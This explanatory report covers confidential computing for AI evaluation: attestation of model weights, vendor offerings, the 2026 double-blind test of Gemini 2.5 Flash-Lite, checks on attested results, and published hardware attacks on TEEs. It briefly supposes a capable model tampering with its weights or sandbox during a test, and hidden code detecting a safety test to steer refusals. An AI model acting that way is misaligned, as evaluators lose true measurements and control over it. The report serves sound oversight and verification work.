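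The model owner can use the cloud provider's key service, which is convenient, but an intruder who takes over the owner's administrator account can then edit the policy and decrypt the weights. The owner can instead build a key service on its own machine, but it then has to write a reliable verifier. For the most dangerous models, the paper cites a stricter arrangement from RAND's work on securing weights, in which the key never leaves the enclave. The owner of such a model may even want to keep the weights from its own staff.

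An evaluator would have to change two things in this design. First, the model owner's key service checks the attestation report, so an outsider may never see it. Second, Pattern Labs and Anthropic treat the user's ability to verify the software as optional, and acknowledge that without it the user has to trust the model owner.

The loader also has the same measurement whichever model it runs, so a vendor could replace its best model with its cheapest and every report would still pass. This doesn't matter to the owner, which knows what it encrypted. For a reader to detect the swap, the loader would have to hash the decrypted weights and include the hash in the report, as the operator's own program did for an open-weight model.

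These gaps reflect the design's aims. Anthropic's *Confidential Inference via Trusted Virtual Machines*, which announced the paper, describes those aims as securing model weights and users' data. It does not mention proving to anyone else which model is running.

### What was on offer by December 2026

Companies use confidential computing for AI mainly to keep users' data private or to protect model weights on other people's hardware. Both uses need attestation, but neither requires a company to tell outsiders which model it is running.

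| Offer | Main purpose | Who checks the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Google's Private AI Compute | Privacy for phone users | Google's internal systems |
| Apple's Private Cloud Compute | Privacy for Apple users | The user's device |
| Cohere's encrypted Model Vault | Privacy for business customers | The customer's software, or Intel |
| NVIDIA's Confidential Bare Metal | Protecting weights on rented or customers' servers | The lab that owns the model |
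| OPAQUE's Weight Custody Manifest | Protecting weights on customers' servers | A key broker that applies the model builder's conditions |

Private AI Compute runs Gemini models for features on Pixel phones. A request goes through servers in AMD enclaves to Google's TPUs, and the reply passes through safety filters in another set of enclaves. Google's *Private AI Compute in the cloud* (2025) describes the TPU machines as a "hardened" platform with properties comparable to a typical TEE's. But at a workshop in October 2025, a Google representative told elsiejang1 that TPUs did not yet support confidential computing. The two statements are probably compatible, since Google could secure and check its own TPUs without giving customers a way to attest them.

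Google commissioned NCC Group to review the system. *Private AI Compute in the Cloud* (Anderson, Bakos Lang and colleagues, 2025) reports on the review, which took 100 person-days and did not cover the AMD platform under the enclaves. According to the report, a central Google system called Borg Prime checks each server's attestation and issues a token, and a separate key store decrypts users' requests only for servers that have one. The phone trusts a Google key and relies on these systems to check the servers.

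Google says that nobody except the user can access the data, "including Google". The reviewers judge that users are well protected from a rogue employee, but that Google as a whole could still expose the data, for example by having Borg Prime issue tokens to altered servers. Anderson and colleagues consider this unavoidable, because a chip has to process the data unencrypted and Google designs the chip.

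This is good protection for users who mainly fear a rogue employee. In an evaluation of Gemini, however, the reader needs to check Google as a company. Google publishes hashes of the system's programs in a public ledger before using them, and in November 2025 it was also planning to let outside experts inspect the attestation evidence. Both would help readers, but the ledger doesn't cover the model's weights.

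Apple built Private Cloud Compute for AI requests too demanding for a phone or laptop. Zhou and colleagues describe it as combining hardware attestation with published software images and servers that keep no data between requests. Outsiders can therefore examine the software the attestation identifies, which is more than most vendors allow. In 2026 Apple began extending the system to Google Cloud, using NVIDIA's confidential GPUs. According to NVIDIA, not even the people who built the system can see users' conversations. But Private Cloud Compute serves Apple's own features, so an evaluator can't use it to test a model that another company sells through an API.

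Cohere, a model vendor, comes closest to what an evaluator needs. Cohere's *Remote Attestation* describes an encrypted version of its Model Vault in which customers receive evidence from both the processor and the GPU. On AMD machines, a program on the customer's side sends a nonce and checks the processor's report, but relies on NVIDIA's service to check the GPU. On Intel machines, Intel Trust Authority does the checking. The code is open source with reproducible builds, and Cohere publishes the expected measurements as signed releases in a public repository called Integritee. Every reply comes with an attestation certificate.

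The evidence covers the firmware, the kernel, the inference software and the container policy, but Cohere does not list the weights among the things it measures. This may be easy to fix. If the open-source code already loads only weights with a fixed hash, a reader could confirm that from the source. Otherwise, Cohere could have the code add the hash to the attestation report. Of the commercial services here, only Cohere's looks like it would need just a modest extension to provide attested inference of a closed model.

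Confidential Bare Metal is aimed at labs that rent whole physical servers. According to Sina's *英伟达扩展机密计算服务，新增裸金属部署选项保护AI模型与数据* (2026), NVIDIA launched it on 21 October 2026 so that frontier developers could protect their models and data on other companies' servers. NVIDIA says the lab operates and verifies the environment itself, which keeps the cloud provider out of the trusted computing base. This protects the lab from the cloud provider but gives a sceptical reader no assurance, because the lab is the model's vendor and is checking its own machines.

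The Weight Custody Manifest, an open standard from the security company OPAQUE, lets a model builder set conditions that a customer's machine must meet before it can decrypt the weights. Help Net Security's *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware* (2026) notes that the public demonstration runs as an ordinary program with made-up evidence, although OPAQUE says it has run the exchange on real hardware.

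Google also lets companies run Gemini on their own premises with NVIDIA's confidential GPUs, which IT-Online says protects both customers' prompts and Google's model. An evaluator with such a machine could perhaps disconnect it from the internet once the model had loaded. Google could not then see the questions or redirect them to another model, but the evaluator would still have to trust Google's claim about which model it had.

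OpenAI and Anthropic have written about confidential computing, mostly as a way to secure model weights. elsiejang1 cites a 2024 post in which OpenAI called for extending trusted computing from processors to AI chips. *Beyond Training* reported in 2026 that neither company documents attested inference through its API. *Private AI clouds are the future of inference* speculates that both are probably building private systems like those Apple, Google and Meta already run.

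The only sign of such work by SpaceXAI, which makes the Grok models, is a mention on NVIDIA's website that SpaceXAI is working with Dell to protect model weights and customers' data on business premises. Microsoft rents out confidential GPUs, but their attestation covers software that the customer installs, not the OpenAI models that Microsoft serves through Azure.

### What a hash of secret weights would prove

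Suppose the invented vendor agrees to everything, and its reports include *W*, a hash of the weights and settings. The operator publishes the 70% score with *W*. Six months later, a customer requests a report from the API and finds the same hash. The customer then knows that the model in use is the one that scored 70%, so the vendor did not give the evaluator a better model than it gives customers. This is valuable because outside tests can't reliably detect such cheating.

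A reader can download an open-weight model's files, recompute the hash *W* and study the weights, but for a closed model the reader has only *W*, a string that the vendor has attached to a product name. The reader can't tell from *W* how large the model is, whether the vendor trained it on the 10,000 questions, or whether it behaves differently when it recognises a test.

A different hash is also hard to interpret, because rounding the weights to 8 bits changes *W*, and so does rearranging the same numbers for another kind of chip. A vendor that serves a model on three chip families might need three hashes for one product. An enclave can sign a statement that one file came from another, as in the preparation step of *Attestable Audits*. That would connect the three hashes but wouldn't prove that the three copies behave alike.

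*W* becomes more useful as people learn more about the model behind it. An enclave could count the model's parameters, run a safety test or search the training data for the questions, and sign each result together with *W*. Customers could then look up what outsiders had established about the model they were using. If a vendor used one product name for two unrelated models, customers who compared reports would see two different hashes with no signed statement linking them.

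### Why vendors might agree or refuse

The strongest commercial reason to adopt confidential computing is that customers want frontier models on machines they control. NVIDIA's *Building a Zero-Trust Architecture for Confidential AI Factories* explains that many companies keep sensitive data outside the public cloud, and that vendors won't send models to those environments without assurance that nobody can extract the weights. A vendor that solves this problem has already built much of what attested inference needs. Demand can also change what hardware companies build. According to elsiejang1, NVIDIA began researching confidential GPUs because a single customer asked for them.

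Honest vendors could also benefit from proving that they serve the model they sell. Zhou and colleagues cite a 2024 audit of companies serving Llama models, in which 11 of 31 services gave replies that didn't match the original weights. The audit relied on Llama's weights being public. Customers of a closed model have no weights to compare against, so a vendor that offered attestation would stand out.

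However, the vendor would give up some secrecy. McCann-Sayles and Verma (2026) point out in *Auditing a frontier model without seeing its weights* that labs consider even the serving code and the size of the weights sensitive. A hash reveals neither, but it does reveal when the model has changed. Today a vendor can adjust a model, round its weights or send some traffic to a smaller model without announcing it. With attestation, customers would notice and ask about every change, even harmless ones. Signed reports could also become evidence in a dispute over what the vendor had promised.

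Zhou and colleagues compared seven groups of standards and regulations, including the EU's AI Act, and found that none requires vendors to let customers verify which model processed a request.

The loss of flexibility probably deters vendors more than the hardware does. Cohere shows that a vendor can give customers attestation reports and open serving code while keeping its model closed. But it does this for separate business deployments, which are much easier to keep stable than a public API that runs on several kinds of chip. So vendors will probably offer attested inference first to large customers, or on a few machines set aside for evaluators. In the second case, readers of an evaluation would still have to ask whether ordinary customers get the same model.

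### Audits that keep the weights hidden

A vendor could also leave its public service unchanged and bring the weights to a separate audit. McCann-Sayles and Verma's company, Tinfoil, which sells confidential computing for AI, calls this a verifiable clean room. It resembles the audit step of *Attestable Audits*, in which the vendor's weights and the auditor's questions are brought together only inside an enclave. In the clean room, the vendor also supplies its serving software, and both sides agree in advance on what will run.

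The clean room also allows tests that an API can't support. Auditors sometimes want to read a model's activations, the intermediate numbers it computes while producing a reply, because they may reveal abilities or motives that don't show in the reply. Tinfoil worked on this with Pour Demain, a Brussels think tank that designed a system to let auditors record and alter activations while restricting what they can take out.

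The restrictions matter because activations can reveal weights. A simple layer of a model multiplies its input *x* by a matrix of weights *A* to give an output *y*:

y = A x

If *x* contains 8,000 numbers, an auditor who collects 8,000 independent pairs of *x* and *y* can solve for every weight in *A*. Zhou and colleagues describe a similar leak from a public API, in which researchers recovered one layer of OpenAI's production models for under $20 using the word probabilities that the API returned at the time.

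Pour Demain tried the instruments on GLM-5.1, an open-weight model with about 744 billion parameters, using eight confidential H200 GPUs. Confidential mode made the model about 33% slower with the instruments attached and 7% slower without them. The instruments can't read activations while the GPU replays a prerecorded series of jobs, so the CPU has to send each job separately, and encryption delays every one.

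McCann-Sayles and Verma give full timings for another test.

| Setup | Unprotected | Confidential mode |
|---|---|---|
| Normal serving | 0.445 s | 0.494 s |
| Separate jobs, no instruments | 1.589 s | 2.114 s |
| Separate jobs with instruments | 1.567 s | 2.168 s |

The full setup is almost five times as slow as normal unprotected serving, but most of the slowdown occurs even without encryption. An auditor can accept that for a few thousand questions. Tinfoil thinks better instruments could avoid much of the slowdown by sending jobs separately only for the layers under study.

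*Securing deep third-party frontier AI evaluations*, a paper at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, proposes a more formal version. It defines a standard interface through which auditors request internal signals, and output controls that limit how much they could learn about the weights. It also describes three deployments that divide trust differently, so that more vendors might agree to take part. The paper describes the confidential hardware as ready for production use, but the interface still has to be built and tested.

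Neither proposal can prove that the lab brings the same weights it serves to the public. McCann-Sayles and Verma list "testing the correct weights" among the benefits for auditors, but the enclave can confirm only that the test used the file the lab supplied. A lab could bring a well-behaved copy to the audit and serve a different one to the public. Ruling that out would require the public service to report the same *W*, so the vendor would again have to attest its own inference. A clean room is more convincing for a model the lab hasn't released, or for one that it will also run in attested deployments such as Cohere's. Google has already taken part in a simpler test that kept both sides' secrets, the 2026 double-blind test of Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite.

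## The 2026 double-blind test of Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite

OpenMined, a nonprofit that writes software for computing on other people's private data, rehearsed the procedure in 2024 with staff from Anthropic and the UK AI Safety Institute, a government body that tests AI models. The rehearsal used public material, before anyone tried the procedure with confidential material. GPT-2, a small language model that anyone can download, stood in for one of Anthropic's closed models, and five rows of the public dataset CAMEL-bio replaced the institute's confidential questions.

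*Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, by Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues, describes an enclave on a Microsoft Azure machine with AMD's SEV-SNP and an NVIDIA H100. Anthropic and the institute each ran a server that held the real asset and a mock, a made-up substitute in the same format. A researcher wrote the test code using only the mocks, then submitted it with rules for its inputs, its outputs and how it could run. Both organisations read and signed the code before their servers sent the real assets to the enclave.

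Agreeing on the computation and running it took 28 minutes and 3 seconds, with everyone on the same call. Moving the assets, running the model and returning the results took 71 seconds of that. The total excludes the time each organisation spent getting permission to take part.

In the rehearsal, the outside researcher could see GPT-2's whole architecture. That does no harm with a public model, but the owner of a closed model would find it unacceptable.

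### Two evaluations with real secrets

Google DeepMind announced a double-blind evaluation of Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite on 27 August 2026. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) explains that until then, either the evaluator had to show its prompts to the vendor or the vendor had to hand over its weights. According to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*, two evaluators tested the model without showing Google their prompts or receiving its weights.

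The first was the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a nonprofit that promotes outside audits of AI companies. Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, announced it in January 2026, according to Fortune's *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits* (2026). AVERI used prompts from AILuminate, a safety benchmark run by the industry consortium MLCommons. AILuminate has 12,000 public practice prompts and 12,000 private ones per language, according to MLCommons' *What is the AILuminate benchmark?* AVERI's prompts came from a reserve that no model had ever processed, and covered hazards such as chemical and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks, hate speech and self-harm. Secrecy matters because a vendor could train a model to refuse known prompts without making it safer on others.

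Singapore's AI Safety Institute went second, with its own private prompts for drawing out content that would be harmful in Singapore.

| | 2024 rehearsal | AVERI, 2026 | Singapore, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | GPT-2 | Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite |
| Questions | Five rows of CAMEL-bio | Reserved AILuminate prompts | The institute's own prompts |
| Secrets at risk | None | Google's weights, MLCommons' prompts | Google's weights, the institute's prompts |
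| Cloud | Microsoft Azure | Google Cloud | Google Cloud |

The claim to be first is narrow. Trask and colleagues mention in their 2026 paper on the method that MLCommons' medical platform had already evaluated encrypted imaging models inside Google's Confidential Space. The combination of a closed language model from a leading lab and another organisation's closed benchmark seems to be new.

That paper has 30 authors, all from the five participating organisations and half from Google. The lead author works for both Google and OpenMined, and OpenMined lists Google among its early funders. The main account of the test therefore comes from people who wanted it to succeed, though they are candid about what went wrong.

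### How the two sides shared one enclave

AVERI's run used a Google a3-highgpu-1g machine with Intel TDX and a single H100. The machine ran Confidential Space, PySyft, and Google's own software for serving Gemini. *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems* (2025) describes PySyft as the open-source core of OpenMined's infrastructure. PySyft accepts each side's code and data and runs nothing until it has both sides' approval.

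The procedure has six steps.

1. Practise. The vendor publishes a mock interface to the model, and the evaluator writes its test code against that. If the model has a standard interface, the vendor can just name it.
2. Launch. One party starts the enclave and pays for it. It can switch the enclave off, but has no other special power over it.
3. Attest. Each party asks the enclave for an attestation report and compares the measurements with the values it expects.
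4. Upload. The vendor sends its weights and serving code, and the evaluator sends its prompts and test code, over encrypted connections that end inside the enclave.
5. Approve. Each party reads the other's code, some of which may be hidden, and tells the enclave whether it agrees.
6. Release. Once both have agreed, the enclave runs the code and sends the result to whichever party they chose beforehand. The host then shuts it down.

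The uploads come before the approvals, so between the two steps only PySyft keeps each side's secrets from the other. The attestation report therefore has to cover PySyft, and both parties need to check the report before sending anything.

Google's power to switch off the enclave was less dangerous in AVERI's test than in an ordinary attested run, because only AVERI could decrypt the replies. Google couldn't simply read them and stop a run that was going badly.

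### Approving code that neither side can fully read

An enclave normally protects one customer from the cloud provider, but here it also has to protect two customers from each other. Trask and colleagues start with a classic puzzle in which two millionaires want to know who is richer without revealing their fortunes. Both can read a short program that compares two numbers, check that an enclave is running it, and type in their balances.

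That works because the program itself isn't secret. Other code might have to be, since a vendor's serving code may reveal how its model is built and an evaluator's test code may reveal its methods. If AVERI approved code it couldn't read, that code might copy the prompts to Google.

The proposed solution relies on the fact that even secret programs consist mostly of ordinary operations. Adding two grids of numbers gives away nothing about Gemini, and the function that does it in PyTorch, a standard AI library, is public and can't send anything over a network. So the vendor may hide part of its code if a tool called syft-restrict, running in the enclave, confirms that the hidden part calls only functions on an agreed allowlist. The evaluator would see something like this invented example:

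```
def answer(prompt):
    x = split_into_tokens(prompt)
    [40 lines hidden: every call is on the allowlist]
    return x
```

The evaluator doesn't learn what the 40 lines compute, but knows that they have no way to contact Google.

This kind of allowlist protects secrecy much better than it protects the score, because forty lines of pure arithmetic could detect a safety test and steer the model towards a refusal without calling any forbidden function.

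It also protects the evaluator's secrets better than the vendor's. Google never needs to receive the replies, so blocking the network is enough to protect the prompts. But the evaluator does receive the output, and hidden test code could leak the weights by copying them into that output. The allowlist for the evaluator's code must therefore also exclude functions that could expose the weights, which is harder to get right.

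### What AVERI had to take on trust

The allowlist didn't cover all of Gemini, because the model uses proprietary components and rebuilding it from open-source layers was too large a job for the pilot. AVERI therefore couldn't inspect all the code, and syft-restrict couldn't verify everything that was hidden. AVERI knowingly accepted that it had to trust that Google's hidden components didn't send the prompts out of the enclave, a guarantee the allowlist was meant to provide.

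The serving software communicated through Unix domain sockets, which link programs on the same machine, so it may not have needed a network. But a program that uses such sockets can usually open network connections too, and Trask and colleagues don't describe anything that would have stopped it.

Google publishes the source code and expected measurements for the Confidential Space operating system, and outsiders have validated its build process. But nobody outside Google can rebuild a particular version and get the same measurement, because each build takes Google's private signing keys as an input. AVERI therefore had to trust that the system in the report was built from the published source.

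Google's services also signed and verified the attestation report, so AVERI relied on Google to reveal any attempt of its own to pass off altered software as the approved version. A repeat of the test could reduce but not eliminate this dependence by using Intel's verifier instead.

These weaknesses undermine the paper's assurance that the cloud provider would have to collude with the chip maker to cheat. That requirement is reassuring when the cloud provider is a neutral third party, but here Google made the model, wrote the hidden code, built the operating system, ran the machine and checked the report, so it might not have needed Intel's or NVIDIA's help. The method described in the paper also requires every participant to verify the report for itself and every layer above the chip's firmware to be built reproducibly, but the pilot met neither condition.

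Even so, the pilot protected the prompts better than Google's API, where they could be logged and later used for training by accident. In the pilot, someone at Google would most likely have had to build a leak deliberately, and Google seems to have had little reason to risk that over the safety score of a cheap model. A government with classified questions about weapons would have good reason to want stronger protection.

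As with Tinfoil's clean room, nothing established that AVERI tested the model that Google's customers use. Google streamed the weights into the enclave at startup, and the paper doesn't mention a hash of them in the attestation report. AVERI could get some evidence by sending a few of AILuminate's public practice prompts to both the enclave and Google's API and comparing the replies.

### No published score, and human graders

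The paper shows that two organisations could agree to run a double-blind test of Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, but doesn't report what they learned about the model's safety. It gives no benchmark scores, number of prompts or run time.

AVERI graded the replies outside the enclave. In the general design, the evaluator receives only aggregate results, but in this run AVERI received the encrypted replies, and its staff decrypted and graded them. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) also reports that AVERI alone did this. Attestation could therefore support claims about which prompts went in and which replies came out, but not about the grades. Human judgement is a sensible way to assess dangerous replies, but AILuminate's official grades come from a set of specially tuned models, so AVERI's scores might not be comparable with them.

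The paper also describes neither a public commitment to the prompts nor a random draw. AVERI and Google could keep their secrets from each other without these steps, but an outsider would need both to believe a score.

The human grading also makes "double-blind" a confusing name. In a medical trial, the term means that neither the patients nor the researchers who assess them know who received the real treatment, so that their expectations can't affect the result. In this test, AVERI's graders knew that every reply came from Gemini, and Google knew about the test and supplied the model. Neither side had access to the other's property. The paper elsewhere calls this "mutual secrecy", which is much clearer. The same enclave could run a test that was blind in the medical sense by mixing replies from several models and hiding from the graders which model wrote each one.

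### A small, old model

Google and OpenMined both describe the model as "frontier class", which is somewhat overstated. Epoch AI's *Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite (Jun 2025)* dates the model's preview to 17 June 2025, 14 months before the announcement. Google has since released 3.1 Flash-Lite and 3.5 Flash-Lite, and Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite* describes 3.5 as based on 3.1.

Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite was also one of Google's cheapest models, at 10 cents per million input tokens. The Decoder's *Google's fastest and cheapest model Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite got smarter* lists its score on Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert knowledge, as 6.9%, compared with 16.0% for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. On a set of hard science questions, the two models scored 66.7% and 86.9%. The strongest models of late 2026 are far more capable.

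The model's small size made the test much easier. If all its weights were in the H100's 80 GB of memory, it has at most about 64 billion parameters at 8 bits each, by the rule of thumb used earlier for open-weight models. Trask and colleagues expect evaluations of the largest models, with trillions of parameters, to need many linked machines, and name this as their next goal.

They say confidential mode reduces computing speed by less than 5%, but they didn't measure this. The figure comes from a 2023 NVIDIA post, and some newer tests found much larger slowdowns on small models.

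Trask and colleagues also speculate that if a model with dangerous hacking skills tampered with its weights or its sandbox during a test, the enclave's hash would no longer match and the machine would halt. That wouldn't happen automatically, because changing a running program can leave the measurements unchanged. Someone would have to add a program that continuously checks for changes, and protect that program from the model.

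### Lawyers and code reviewers

According to Trask and colleagues, legal agreements and code review now take longer than computing, though they don't say how long either took in 2026. Computing also took little of the 28-minute rehearsal, just 71 seconds, even though the rehearsal involved no secrets that would raise legal concerns.

Some of this should take less work with repetition. Google and AVERI could reuse a contract, and a reviewer who has approved one version of the serving code needs to read only the changes in the next. The long-run hope is for a symbol like the padlock that browsers used to show for encrypted websites. Participants in the 2024 call had already asked for one. The padlock works because browser makers decide in advance which certificate authorities to trust. For evaluations, someone would have to decide which code deserves the symbol, and that would be difficult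 for Google's hidden components.

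## Checking an attested result

Suppose the operator ran everything on a confidential VM with Intel's TDX and published its source code. The reader has the full record, from the statement down to the final hash F, along with a signature and an attestation report. Seven checks determine how far the reader can trust the 70% figure. Their order matters because a measurement, for instance, is worth comparing only after the reader knows that a real chip signed it.

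### Seven checks in order

1. Signature chain. The reader checks the signature on the report and follows the certificates up to the root certificate that the chip maker publishes. If this fails, the report is damaged or someone made it up without a suitable chip. A record may contain only a verification service's token, and then the reader has to check the token's signature too. A token is just text, so careless software can read the word "verified" in it without checking who wrote it.

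2. Freshness. A reader who arrives months later can't send a nonce, but the beacon can supply one. If the program used the beacon value from the draw as its nonce, the report can't be older than that value, and an outside timestamp on the finished record limits how much newer it can be. Warning signs are a nonce that the operator chose itself, or a gap of several days between the beacon round and the timestamp. The first could hide an old report from a machine whose keys have since leaked. The second gives the operator time to make several runs and pick one.

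3. Firmware version and revocation. The report lists the chip's firmware versions, which the reader compares with the maker's security notices. Intel, for example, names version 1.5.28 and earlier of its TDX module as vulnerable on 4th- and 5th-generation Xeon processors. The reader also looks for the chip's certificate on the maker's list of revoked ones. A failure usually appears as a status such as "out of date". An operator might prefer an unpatched machine, since a known flaw could let someone interfere with a run that looks protected. The reader's own tools need the same attention, because Intel had to fix a flaw in versions 1.14 to 1.23 of its attestation software.

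4. Debug mode. A flag in the report shows whether the enclave started in debug mode. The flag is obvious in the raw report but may be missing from a summary. An operator could use debug mode to copy secret questions or change marks during the run.

5. Measurement. The reader, or someone the reader trusts, builds the image from source and computes the measurement it should have. Free tools help with this, such as sev-snp-measure for AMD machines, which the primer *AMD SEV-SNP* (2026) lists. If the two values differ, the innocent explanation is a build that isn't reproducible, but a loosened scoring rule would look the same. Even a match leaves some work, because a program can read settings that the measurement doesn't cover. Gloria Z (2026), in *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance*, considers such gaps perhaps the most likely failure of all, and notes that an audit of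 WhatsApp's private AI system put heavy emphasis on them. The reader should therefore look in the code for every file, variable and address that the program reads after launch.

6. The enclave's key. The reader hashes the nonce and the enclave's public key together and compares the result with the custom field in the report. The same public key should then verify the signature on F. If the field is empty or different, nothing connects the report to the score. The operator could have taken a genuine report from an honest run and attached it to an invented result.

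7. Linked hashes. The reader recomputes H, L, X, M and F from the published data, and the first one that differs shows where the trouble starts. If H and L match but X doesn't, the published replies differ from those the enclave received, so someone may have corrected a few before releasing them.

The sixth check is harder for anyone who must send secrets to a running enclave, as the university does with its corpus. SC Media's *Confidential computing's remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) describes research led by Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden into seven ways of tying a report to an encrypted connection. None stopped an attacker from showing the client a legitimate server's report while receiving the client's data on another machine. Sakurai (2026) argues in *TEE Anchor* that an attacker can defeat the better methods only after obtaining a private key from inside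 the enclave or the chip, which normally takes a physical attack. The university can reduce the risk by encrypting the corpus key with the public key in the report, as AWS's key service does.

### A complete record and a weak one

Both of the records below contain a genuine attestation report, and an operator could put the word "attested" on either.

| Check | Complete record | Weak record |
|---|---|---|
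| Signature chain | Leads to Intel's root certificate | The same |
| Freshness | The beacon value is the nonce, and an outside authority timestamped the record 40 minutes later | The operator chose the nonce, and there is no timestamp |
| Firmware | Up to date on the day of the run, certificate not revoked | Out of date |
| Debug mode | Off, and the image has no login service | Off, but the image includes a login service |
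| Measurement | Two outsiders rebuilt the image and got the same value | A hash with no source code |
| Enclave's key | The report contains it, and it verifies the signature on F | The custom field is empty |
| Linked hashes | All five match the published data | A spreadsheet of 200 marks |

The strongest claim that the complete record supports is roughly this:

> Unless someone broke the chip's protection or misused Intel's keys, a program that anyone can read drew 200 questions from a corpus fixed before the seed existed. It sent them to a server with a valid certificate for the vendor's hostname, and 140 of the replies were correct under a rule published beforehand.

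The claim leaves out which weights answered, and whether the operator made other runs elsewhere. For the weak record, the strongest claim is much shorter:

> A genuine Intel chip once ran some program with this hash. The operator also says that the model got 140 questions right.

The second sentence there doesn't depend on attestation. If the operator added the enclave's key to the report and signed the total with it, readers could combine the two sentences and conclude that a program only the operator has read produced the figure of 140. That is slightly better, but the program might be a single line that prints "140". Publishing the source code without the key binding wouldn't help either, because readers would have no proof that the program they were inspecting produced the score.

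A complete record can also become weaker evidence over time. Suppose researchers publish a flaw in the run's firmware version a month after the run. The signatures still verify, but someone may have already known about the flaw at the time of the run. How much this matters depends on whether the operator could have exploited it.

### How private-inference services do on such checks

Several companies sell access to open-weight models that run in enclaves and let customers check the attestation reports. An operator might run a judge model on one of these services. The public registry *Is private inference real yet?* tests them automatically every day and adds a manual verdict on matters a script can't assess, such as backdoors and how each company announces changes.

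In a May 2026 snapshot, the registry listed 22 models from four services, and only one model passed every automated check that its design required. Eleven gave no usable evidence, in some cases because the request timed out or the model was missing, which doesn't prove that they had none. Tinfoil and NEAR AI were the only services to earn the better manual verdict, called Stage 1, although all six of Tinfoil's listings were blank. NEAR AI's verdict applies only if the customer uses a strict client program.

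The other eleven listings all had a valid Intel report with a fresh nonce and a properly bound key. Their problems lay elsewhere.

Two models that the service RedPill obtained from a supplier called Chutes came without evidence about the GPU or a hash of the serving code. A customer could tell that a genuine Intel machine had answered, but not what it was running. An evaluator who used such a service as a judge could record only that the chip was genuine.

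RedPill's models from another supplier, Phala, failed even though the report was accurate and every signature was valid. They ran on a development version of the operating system, which includes remote login, and a startup script installed a login key that the operator supplied. The measurement covered that script, so the report correctly described a machine that its operator could log in to. According to the registry, no check by the customer can fix this, but switching to the production version of the system would.

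Phala's verification software also read the tokens from NVIDIA and Intel without checking their signatures. The registry relied on the same software and, by its own account, inherited the problem, so some of its own passes are based on unverified tokens.

NEAR AI's gateway, the machine that customers reach first, had no list of approved software for the machines behind it, so it would have accepted any up-to-date TDX machine. A customer could close this gap only by using a client that requires particular measurements. That client also compares the name of the model that answers with the name of the one requested. On 5 May 2026, this check caught the live service answering with Qwen3.5-122B when the customer had requested DeepSeek-V3.1. An evaluator's program should include the comparison, which takes one line of code, although it catches a substitution only if the service reports the true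 name of the model that answers.

The services may have fixed these faults since these results were collected. But the companies compete on being verifiable, and most of the faults were in configuration, where a customer who checked only for a valid signature would miss them.

### How researchers have broken TEEs

The seven checks assume that the chip protects the enclave and that nobody else can sign or falsify its reports. Researchers have shown several times that both assumptions can fail.

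Side channels are the mildest kind of attack. The host observes how the enclave uses shared parts of the processor and infers information from the timing. Intel's *TDXRay* (2026) responds to a paper by researchers at the University of California San Diego, the German research centre CISPA and Google, who say a malicious host can infer sensitive data from confidential VMs in this way. Intel says software inside the enclave can prevent the leak by following Intel's published guidelines. AMD's *TDXRay* classes the techniques as known and out of scope. In an evaluation, a side channel mainly threatens the secrecy of the questions. It doesn't alter a score unless it reveals the enclave's signing key.

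Flaws in processors and firmware are worse, because they may let the host change what happens inside the enclave. In January 2026, researchers at CISPA disclosed StackWarp, a flaw that affects five generations of AMD processors. According to The Hacker News' *New StackWarp Hardware Flaw Breaks AMD SEV-SNP Protections on Zen 1–5 CPUs* (2026), a malicious host could take control of programs inside a confidential VM and steal private keys from it. AMD rated the flaw as medium severity and had already released fixes in 2025 for most of the affected processors.

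*Fabricked* (Schlüter, Wech and Shinde, 2026) went further and forged attestation reports. The attack makes the security processor on AMD's chips proceed as if it had set up the protections when it has not. It needs no physical access, and Tom's Hardware's *Researchers attack AMD's Infinity Fabric to bypass hardware security protections with 'Fabricked'* reports a 100% success rate. The researchers confirmed the attack on AMD's Zen 5 chips, and AMD issued firmware updates that also cover Zen 3 and Zen 4. Other attacks on the same part of the chip followed. One was BreakFAST, and AMD gave the flaws behind it two official vulnerability numbers, according to XCA, a website that collects these attacks. XCA's *Mior* (2026) describes a September attack that again lets a malicious host forge reports with software alone.

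*Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) describes probably the most damaging result for AMD's older EPYC Milan processors, a software-only attack that extracts the secret used to derive a chip's attestation keys. Anyone with that secret could presumably sign as a fully updated chip, which would make checking that machine's firmware version useless.

All of these attacks require control of the host's software or firmware. The attacks on the memory bus (the wires between the processor and its memory) also require someone to open the machine and fit a small circuit board called an interposer.

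### The memory-bus attacks of 2025 and 2026

*TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026) describes carrying out such an attack for under $1,000 with second-hand parts, tweezers and a soldering iron. Many people used to dismiss these attacks as expensive laboratory work, and the paper cites an earlier estimate of about $170,000 for the equipment.

Interposers work because the makers of server chips adopted a simpler form of encryption so that they could protect up to a terabyte of memory instead of 512 megabytes. The same data in the same place always looks the same when encrypted, which some attacks exploit to work out secrets. The processor also doesn't check that what it reads back is the latest version, so other attacks feed it old data.

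| | WireTap (2025) | Battering RAM (2025) | TEE.fail (2025) | DDRop (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memory | DDR4 | DDR4 | DDR5 | DDR5 |
| Platforms | Intel SGX | Intel SGX, AMD SEV-SNP | Intel SGX and TDX, AMD SEV-SNP | Intel SGX and TDX, AMD SEV-SNP |
| Access | Physical | Physical, brief | Physical | Physical, brief |
| Cost of parts | Under $1,000 | About $50 | Under $1,000 | $159 |
| Intel's attestation keys | Extracted | Open to attack | Extracted | Not extracted, but reports forged |

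SGX is Intel's older technology for enclaves that hold one program. The WireTap attack recovered the key that signs SGX reports. eSecurity Planet's *WireTap Attack Exposes Intel SGX DDR4 Weakness* explains that an attacker with that key can pose as genuine SGX hardware. According to The Hacker News (2025), the Battering RAM attack could read or change protected data on Intel machines and insert backdoors into confidential VMs on AMD machines.

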